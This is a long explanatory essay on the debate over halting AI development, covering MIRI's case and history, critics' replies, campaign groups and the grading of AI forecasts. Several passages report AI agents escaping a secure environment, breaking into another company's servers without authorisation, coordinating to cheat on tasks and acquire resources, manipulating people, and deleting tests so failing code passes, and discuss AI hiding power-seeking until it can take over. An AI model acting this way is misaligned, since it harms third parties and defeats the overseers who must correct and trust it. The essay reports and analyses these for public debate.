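Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works with AI only while a system is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. After that, they argue, a single failure would be final. Earlier tests might not reveal the danger, because a system that wanted power would have good reason to behave until it could seize power. They compare the problem to building a space probe, whose faults often appear only after launch.

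Irving explains the difference with a made-up example in which 20 percent of attempts to make a superintelligent model capable fail, and so do 20 percent of attempts to align one. A capability failure leaves the company with a weak model and sets it back a generation, whereas an alignment failure produces a model that takes over the world. If each generation's risk were independent, three generations in a row would all be safe only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

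Mechanize sees no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for example, would be hard for governments to shut down but cannot conquer the world. Mechanize argues that AI will presumably pass through similar intermediate stages, and that people can correct problems as they appear. It credits this gradual correction with making OpenAI's models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

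Alexander also complains that Sable, the AI in the book's story, becomes dangerous suddenly, thanks to an invented technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. He writes that if the authors think something like this is likely, it is their main disagreement with moderates and they should defend it properly. He has argued with them about it before and still does not understand why they expect such a jump. A commenter on MIRI's essay estimates that three years of working with near-human AI, instead of a sudden jump, would make a takeover about three times less likely. That would lower MIRI's estimate of the risk from 90 percent to 30 percent.

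Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people raised hostile dragons, it would not matter much how slowly the dragons grew up. As Mechanize points out, no evidence supports this analogy. Irving has a better reason to worry. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than their human supervisors, because people will no longer be able to tell which answers to reward.

One proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate while a human judges. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested the idea with people, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving says researchers still have no good solution to this.

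Kraus hopes that each generation of AI will help align the next, but MIRI doubts that it will. The report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, which MIRI cites, argues that AI capable of doing years' worth of new science would have many chances to take catastrophic, irreversible actions along the way. Kraus accepts that there are risks, but finds it hard to rule out a system that is both clever enough to help and safe enough to use.

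Gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes, but a company can still waste that time. Both sides can cite OpenAI's experience in 2026. The company changed course after the July attack, much as Mechanize would predict, but it had missed a warning sign in May. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

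### ControlAI and PauseAI

Some campaigners make a similar demand with much less theory. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti runs, wants governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines this as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and argues that no method exists to contain or control it. People who accept that can support a ban without a theory of what the system's goals would be, because they believe nobody could overrule it if its goals turned out badly.

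Miotti also argues from the companies' conduct. In August, Bilge and Miotti (2026) highlighted two news stories about OpenAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. The company had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether a model has reached such a threshold. This evidence about one company's readiness would matter even to someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

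ControlAI spends much of its effort on lawmakers. It has briefed more than 400 in four countries, and over 125 in Britain support its campaign. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Hunt, who supports a ban, wants Britain to lead the way. A bill introduced in September by the MP Alex Sobel would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In principle, such a ban is narrower than the halt MIRI wants, since companies could keep improving models that fell short of superintelligence. How much narrower depends on how early regulators would step in.

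PauseAI would step in earlier, since it also wants to stop advanced general-purpose AI. It demands that people first learn to control superintelligence, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Someone can support that rule without believing that catastrophe is likely, as long as they believe that nobody yet knows how to avoid one.

### What Irving wants done about a 50 percent risk

Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British government, and he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He uses this figure, which he does not claim is precise, to express how many basic questions about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it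 is too late to change course.

He concludes from this that "the time to pause AI development is now". The argument does not depend on the number being exactly 50, because if the evidence will not arrive in time, waiting for it amounts to deciding to continue.

In the June interview he had described three levels of government action, and he wanted governments to attempt all of them:

- Any government can build defences by itself, against biological attacks, hacking and perhaps AI persuasion.
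- When a company is close to training a very dangerous model, governments can arrange a temporary pause of at least a few months. Developers would move staff and computing power to safety, and could afford safer methods that run two to ten times slower.
- Several countries can agree by treaty to a longer slowdown or pause.

Irving thinks it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but he guesses that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow AI development if they all agreed. He is fairly relaxed about the economic cost because businesses have barely learned to use existing models, and he thinks they would keep finding new uses even if training stopped for ten years. He concedes that the world would lose some benefits of stronger models.

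Irving's pause might be much shorter than MIRI's. MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers, and doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a correct solution. Irving thinks researchers have tried so few approaches that some important problems might be solved within six months or a year, if the mathematics turns out to be simple. He calls these prospects "glimmers of hope", so they are weak grounds for planning a short pause.

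### How likely must catastrophe be to justify a halt?

MIRI's estimate requires near certainty about each of the five premises. If someone gives every premise the same probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the overall risk is the product of the five probabilities. Small differences in confidence about each premise can therefore make a large difference to the overall risk. None of the people below arrived at their figures this way.

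| Confidence in each premise | Overall risk | Who gives a similar figure | What they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | MIRI's research leaders | A worldwide ban |
| 87% | 50% | Irving | A pause now, and a treaty if possible |
| 76% | 25% | Alexander, who puts the risk somewhat lower | Transparency, safety research and help for responsible companies |
| 63% | 10% | Geoffrey Hinton, in the figure he would give governments | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe |

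Hinton has also put the risk above 50 percent, so his support for a prohibition may not rest on the lower figure. But a 10 percent risk could be enough to justify one. A 10 percent chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive, so halving that risk would be worth an enormous sacrifice. Doubting one premise therefore doesn't refute the case for a halt. Even if the other four premises were certain, a critic would have to give the doubtful one less than a 1 percent chance of being true to bring the risk below 1 percent.

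The case for a halt also depends on three premises beyond MIRI's five: that the extra time would make superintelligence safer, that governments could enforce a ban, and that milder measures would be inadequate. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to last for decades, and tentatively suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment. Alexander thinks their proposal fits their assumptions and accepts that the major powers could run such a regime once they had agreed to it, but he questions how anyone would get them to agree.

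Someone can also accept all five premises and still see no point in campaigning for a halt. In an April 2022 post presented as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky wrote that survival was "unattainable" and that MIRI's new strategy would be to help humanity die with dignity. He now campaigns for a worldwide ban, though Kraus observes that he is no less pessimistic than he was then.

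## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to seeking a halt?

MIRI at first wanted to build superintelligence, then spent most of its history trying to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a system friendly and concluded that the assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to the problem now called alignment.

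For another decade or so, its leaders thought they might have to build the first safe superintelligence themselves, and they recruited people in the meantime. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning and AI led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute helped run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and began to focus on mathematics.

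### Agents that are part of the world

MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it called agent foundations, in 2014. Textbook theories usually treat a decision-maker as separate from its surroundings, like someone playing a video game, but a real AI would be part of the world it was reasoning about. It would be much smaller than that world, it would have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others. MIRI wanted a mathematical account of how such a system could reason and make decisions reliably.

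MIRI also wanted to know how to build a system that reliably learns what to value. In *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, its researchers argued that early theoretical work would make it easier to design an aligned system later, though they did not expect to produce a blueprint.

Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI at the time, called this kind of work "deconfusion" in *2018 update our new research directions*. He meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. In his example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 would have got into a muddle if asked to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts of infinity, and now an ordinary student can avoid the muddle. Soares thought that people discussing alignment were still confused in the same way.

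One of the problems MIRI worked on was how to be reasonably unsure about mathematics. Suppose a digit of pi is so far along that nobody has calculated it. A sensible estimate of the chance that it is a 7 is about 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that estimate, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore give the statement a probability of either 0 or 1. In effect, the theory assumes unlimited time to calculate. An AI checking whether a change to its own code was safe could face the same difficulty, because the answer might follow from the code but take far too long to work out.

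MIRI's researchers published a partial solution, logical induction, in 2016. They treated probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements. If a fast program could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, the prices must be failing to reflect some pattern. The researchers proved that an algorithm can set prices that no such program can exploit. For digits of pi that show no pattern, the probability it gives each possible value approaches 10 percent long before it can calculate the digits.

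Logical induction is real progress on an old puzzle, but it did not make any AI system safer. Soares called it an interesting hint and acknowledged that working AI researchers did not use it. The algorithm is much too slow to be practical. He was excited by it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of the matter.

MIRI could not even state some of its other problems precisely. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo reasons about a Go board, so it would not try to take over the world however many chips it ran on. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is wrong about much of the real world but still reasons about it, while a chess program does not. Soares could not say exactly what the difference is, and without a definition, nobody can prove that a given system does not reason about the real world. So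 when MIRI says that alignment is not solved, it means that researchers lack the concepts to say what a solution must guarantee, rather than that a known method needs a few more years of engineering.

### The unpublished research

In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. MIRI kept its mathematical programme but started new research directions. It hoped the work would eventually help a responsible project build a limited system, just capable enough to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe.

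The new work involved much more software. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with an equally general training method that would produce systems people could understand and direct. MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to test some deeper alignment problems in working programs. Soares did not expect the results to be useful for tasks like classifying cat pictures any time soon, but he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built dangerous AI.

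MIRI also decided to keep most results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained the risk of publishing by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces a rounded number with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory, however, helped people invent machine learning. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be more like probability theory, publishing them could speed up capabilities research, and it might take years to find out which kind they were.

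Secrecy also seemed to help the researchers think. They reported that they had been shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism. It also meant that when the project failed, most outsiders could not see which ideas MIRI had tried, so they could not judge whether another team might have made them work.

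### "Largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he announced that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for new ideas.

Soares did not know why MIRI's alignment research had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. Part of his reason for stopping was time. If the work was going too slowly to finish before dangerous AI arrived, it was better to try something else, even if the work might have succeeded eventually.

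MIRI's public research did better. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their environment. Vanessa Kosoy worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. Both address weaknesses in the textbook picture of an agent. But MIRI had placed most of its hopes in the secret work, and it remained pessimistic about nearly everyone else's proposals too.

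MIRI had no replacement plan for the next two years. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". His "Death with Dignity" post followed in April 2022. Its pessimism was serious, though the strategy in its title was a joke. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises Yudkowsky as wanting people to maximise the "log odds" of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and taking the logarithm gives equal weight to every doubling of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent therefore counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 67 percent. By that measure, people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed still have plenty of reason to work.

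The reply called talk of dying with dignity depressing and doubted that it would help anyone do useful work. Its title suggests a different attitude, borrowed from card games, where a player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand. The disagreement was mostly about motivation, and neither attitude implied a particular next step for MIRI.

### Why politics began to look easier

MIRI turned to seeking a halt after the release of ChatGPT. In its January 2024 update, it explained that it had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that it had been pleasantly surprised by how people outside the field reacted to the danger. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking everyone present how likely they thought doomsday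 was.

So MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, part of which would now support those two aims. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

"In time" meant within roughly a decade. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for the arrival of human-level general AI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher expected it to take 52.

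Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work, and technical arguments aimed at regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She also doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation within one to three years. Five years earlier, Soares had similarly written that MIRI's strengths did not lie in outreach.

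### The case for blunt speech

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". It expected normal politics to fail at this. Politicians build coalitions by compromising, and MIRI feared that they would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it no longer worked. It thought politicians would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they really believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

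Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. She gave three reasons for refusing:

- Many other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach. Some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public.
- Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and they are tired of it.
- A demand as large as a worldwide shutdown needs the full argument behind it, because a milder argument would not persuade anyone to go that far.

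The third reason seems the best. If MIRI publicly argued only for reporting rules, it would struggle to explain later why it wanted a treaty that stopped the whole industry. The first reason depends on other groups continuing the diplomatic work, so it is a reason for one organisation to be blunt, but not for all of them.

MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings. A commenter on the January update worried that if alignment appeared to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another commenter, defending MIRI, replied that it should say what it believed, and that people ought to trust it less if it proved wrong. This commenter also admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment could be solved in time. The judgement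 about whether technical research can succeed in time is therefore important to the whole campaign.

### What the campaign has achieved

By its own account, MIRI has won attention but not yet the policy it wants. At the end of 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, aiming to raise $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year, and much of its effort had gone into the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Millions of people had watched interviews with its authors, and some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, but it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

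MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), gives more evidence of this kind. The astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson ended a public debate by calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence. A documentary about AI risk, for which two MIRI staff members gave interviews, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, though MIRI admitted that it had not reached "a critical mass". The newsletter also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who held a forum on the danger in April and told viewers that the Senate had not seriously discussed it.

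The mood changed in the autumn. After Jacob Coxon's resignation and the statements by company heads, MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It is hard to say how much MIRI caused the change. It had been warning about extinction for more than twenty years, but ChatGPT, the Hugging Face attack and defections from the companies also frightened people, and most of the company heads who spoke want a slowdown, not a halt. MIRI dropped its secret research because results were coming too slowly for the deadline, and a treaty could easily come too slowly as well.

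### Does MIRI's failure show that nobody will succeed?

MIRI's failure is rather weak evidence about other approaches. Of the three explanations Soares gave in 2020, only one, that the subject is too hard, would apply to everyone. The other two, bad execution and a mistaken theory, would apply mainly to MIRI.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much MIRI's failure should matter. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is solvable within the available time, and that if it is, any one serious attempt has a 5 percent chance of solving it. After one failure, the chance that it is solvable falls only to 49 percent. After fifteen independent failures, it falls to 32 percent. But if all fifteen teams started from the same mistaken ideas, their failures would provide little more evidence than one failure.

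A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update estimates that only ten to twenty people have ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them share the same basic concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but did not take the last step, which Einstein then took quite suddenly. Alignment might also look hopeless until someone finds the right concepts. This is a good argument against being certain that it is hopeless. However, nobody can make such a breakthrough happen on schedule, and waiting for one could be disastrous with AI in a way that it wasn't in physics.

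MIRI never claimed that its own failure settled the matter. It had also studied other groups' proposals and thought that most either worked on something other than the central difficulty or assumed it away. If this separate argument is right, it applies to much more than MIRI's own projects. But the people making it held many of the assumptions behind the failed research, so it adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

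MIRI can justify a halt without showing that no approach to alignment can work. In the example above, even if the problem has a 49 percent chance of being solvable, the 51 percent chance that it isn't would be an excellent reason to buy time. The stronger claim, that no approach can work, matters for deciding whether people should stop doing technical work. MIRI's experience is a much better argument for buying time than for giving up on research.

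### Should technical work continue?

Joe Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but he disagrees with campaigners who think the safety community should more or less give up on technical progress and work almost entirely on restraint. He thinks that even if alignment is hard, it is well worth trying to make AI systems safe, above all the systems that would do alignment research themselves.

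Part of his reason is that restraint may never happen, which would leave only technical work. Restraint may also not last, since a government could leave an agreement after an election and some developers might continue in secret. Carlsmith can imagine a pause of a few years but has serious doubts about one lasting decades. If a pause ended after three years and nobody had done any alignment research, the world would return to the race knowing little more than before. He also thinks countries are less likely to accept a halt that comes with no plan for approving safe systems later.

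MIRI (2024) instead argued, in a briefing on extinction risk, for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary" and saw no viable quick fixes. Soares and Yudkowsky go further than some of their colleagues. According to the 2024 update, they believe people should not attempt technical alignment at all at humanity's present level of intelligence. They would therefore use a halt to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying human brains into computers.

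This would also avoid a problem with Carlsmith's plan. MIRI points out that regulators may find it very hard to tell when AI has become safe enough for development to continue. It expects them to find it much easier to tell whether a method of enhancing people has worked, and the risks are far lower. Carlsmith replies to this kind of proposal that even enhanced researchers may eventually have to study actual AI systems, which would raise the same questions about safety and approval.

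Recent progress makes automated research look more promising than it did when MIRI gave up its main project in 2020. MIRI's newsletter reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Such a model might have greatly sped up some of MIRI's old mathematical work. It is less clear that it could have found the question for Soares to ask about AlphaGo and the hunter-gatherer, and people would still have to decide whether to trust its answer.

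In practice the two sides are close. MIRI still does a small amount of alignment research, and Carlsmith wants governments to be able to stop development. Their choice of what to work on depends largely on how long they think a halt could last. MIRI's plan relies on enhancing human intelligence, which would probably take decades, so it needs a halt lasting about that long. If governments can sustain a halt for only a few years, alignment research on existing systems is the better use of the time, even though MIRI's own attempt at it failed.

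## Whose predictions held up, and who changed their mind?

Arguments about a halt depend on forecasts of how fast AI will improve and how it will behave. By late 2026, some of these forecasts were old enough to check. People who expected fast progress were more accurate than those who expected slow progress. Forecasts that AI will act against its developers are much harder to score because most concern systems that nobody has built yet.

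### What makes a forecast gradable

Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. In August 2025, for example, MIRI wrote that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Arrival in 2026, 2035 or 2044 would fit this forecast about equally well.

By early 2022, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, had given AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had given it at least 16 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour his view of AI progress by about two to one. This modest shift does not extend to their views on whether AI will kill people.

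Graders also need to guard against deciding afterwards what would have counted as a success. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) therefore states in advance what evidence would change each of its verdicts. It grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that predicted human-level general AI (AGI) by 2027. Of the eight major predictions it grades, three were on track, four were still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

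Even a correct forecast may not show much insight. In *The Reverent in the Right*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) objects to treating predictions that come true as "secret sorcery", and argues that predictions can become self-fulfilling when people ignore critics. For example, if company heads believe that a race is inevitable, they will probably race.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were poor. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. That is a reason to distrust the dates he gives, but weak evidence against the arguments he developed after he stopped trying to build superintelligence as soon as possible.

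Yudkowsky's best-known list of those arguments is *AGI Ruin*, a 43-point post from June 2022 that he described as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Christiano replied a week later, agreeing with about half. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc compared both texts with what had happened since. While still agreeing with most of Yudkowsky's list, lc concluded that four years of progress had fit Christiano's reply better.

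Christiano's main success was predicting how AI would become useful. He expected developers to train models on many short tasks, and the models to speed up fields such as software engineering by working closely with people. Yudkowsky had focused on a system that would have to do something as hard as designing nanotechnology after training on much easier problems. If AI can do a lot of useful safety research before it is dangerous, developers have more options than Yudkowsky allowed for in his list.

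Some of lc's other verdicts are less certain. Yudkowsky had written that skills generalise, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. lc called this wrong in practice, because companies spend billions on training models for particular skills, and models improve fastest at those skills. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this training raises those skills only a little above a model's general ability. He said that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that they remain poor at the conceptual research that alignment needs. Another commenter, who mostly sided with lc, thought that only the companies' internal numbers could settle the question.

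lc also wrote, in about April 2026, that AI agents accept changed instructions without resisting, and that the failures people had feared were not appearing in practice. This was a fair summary of the public evidence at the time. By the end of July, everyone knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that is harder to square with lc's account.

Yudkowsky's usual defence, as lc reports it, is that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. He says his claims are about "powerful" AI and that he should not have to forecast the next few years. This is possible in principle, but outsiders cannot check his judgement until the outcome is known. lc adds that some people who disagree with Yudkowsky predicted the path rather well. Someone replying to lc thinks this is too generous, since Christiano also made mistakes. Christiano used to expect a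 fairly slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. According to the reply, he now gives this only a 40 percent chance.

At least one of Yudkowsky's forecasts has a probability and a deadline. In September 2022, he created a betting market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. A commenter on lc's review says Yudkowsky bet the probability down to 25 percent. Even this forecast will be hard to interpret, because a "no" could mean that researchers understand very little or that the patterns are not very new.

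### The book after one year

Nobody can test the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* yet, because it is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and nobody has. The book also predicts that earlier systems will show no simple relationship between what developers intend and what an AI ends up wanting, and it calls a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict".

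On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) published the retrospective *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They write that Anthropic's Mythos model reached the hacking ability of a nation state and that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May. Groups of agents at OpenAI, they say, coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for others. They also mention an incident at Anthropic in which AI agents manipulated people instead of computers.

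Some of this language comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described a series of secret "AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objects to it and cites Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better ways of containing them, but he thinks Patel's wording misleads. The wording matters for grading the book because calling the agents a "civilization" investigating its own mortality already makes them sound like the kind of mind the book warns about. It is on record that many agents broke into another company's servers without permission.

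The attack itself fits both the book's theory and Mechanize's view that people can correct AI's faults as they appear, so it shouldn't move anyone far towards either. It should count most against the view that ordinary training already made agents reliably obedient.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes them as "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they don't change their minds when the evidence changes. They did change on politics, at least. *AGI Ruin* said that an agreement among the leading powers not to build AGI would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. lc counts this as a mistake because Yudkowsky and Soares now campaign for a worldwide stop, but a commenter points out that the original sentence already allowed for one. So Yudkowsky's argument stayed much the same, but he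 became more hopeful that governments might listen.

### Did anyone predict that AI would not understand human values?

Language models can usually tell whether an action would upset people. Some critics think this counts against the early fears about alignment, but MIRI says it never predicted that models would lack this ability.

The dispute goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagined a machine that grants wishes with no understanding of what people want. A man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her body clear. His wish left out nearly everything he cared about, and Yudkowsky argued that no short list of extra conditions would fix it.

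In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that essays like this had predicted people would struggle to give a computer any usable description of what they value. By then anyone could describe a plan to GPT-4 and get a sensible opinion of whether it was acceptable. Barnett claimed that specifying human values had turned out to be much easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI should be more optimistic as a result. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would stay ignorant of those values.

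Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had always worried about what an AI wants rather than what it knows. A superintelligence would understand human values, he said, but might not care about them. He later added a note to the 2007 essay saying that people were misrepresenting it. MIRI's account has some support from as early as 2013, when Rob Bensinger, who later co-wrote *The Problem*, wrote an essay called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

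Both sides expected capable AI to know what people value, so a chatbot's good moral judgement doesn't show which side was right. Barnett has a better case about specification. In 2007 nobody had a program that could read a plan and predict whether a decent person would object to it. Developers can now use one model to evaluate another's behaviour during training, which is useful even if the evaluator makes mistakes. MIRI is right that this doesn't solve the problem it considers most important, but that doesn't mean MIRI expected it.

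Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of Mechanize, later used the historical record to support their charge that nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. They write that the two did not anticipate language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way.

How a model acts when rules get in its way is better evidence than how it acts in friendly conversation. MIRI had been drawing this distinction, and the OpenAI agents that continued an attack they thought was probably unauthorised are an example of it. But companies can change how models behave. A commenter on lc's review notes that newer models are less likely than earlier ones to make a failing program pass its tests by deleting the tests.

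Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes a narrower claim, that nobody knew how to make an AI's goals refer to things in the world rather than to what it senses or the reward it receives. Deleting the tests is an example of the failure he had in mind, since the program looks fixed but isn't. lc first dismissed the argument, then conceded in the comments that the review had attacked a straw man and promised to remove that section. The commenters who argued about it agreed that developers have no reliable way to choose a model's goals, but disagreed about whether the particular obstacle Yudkowsky described was real.

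### AI 2027 and its moving dates

In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. They called the scenario their "best guess" and included numbers that readers could check.

The title of AI 2027 made the year look like a firmer prediction than it was. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI, and that its median forecasts, the dates by which it gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

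Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that progress on the measures they could count was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They thought most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on track, such as AI agents that were impressive but unreliable. The results varied a lot:

- The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent.
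- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- A leading company's valuation was supposed to reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's had reached that figure by October.

The overall grade depends on how the grader combines these results. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The two forecasters preferred the first method, which gave them the lower grade. They also admitted an error in one of their original graphs. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace their model implied. In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75 percent.

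They moved their own forecasts later, then earlier again. At the start of 2026, they were forecasting when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In November, they mainly forecast when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

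| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The April change followed several months of unexpectedly fast progress in coding, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains in detail. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder would have to be, from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

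Less than three months later they made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the 2025 scenario did not reach until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

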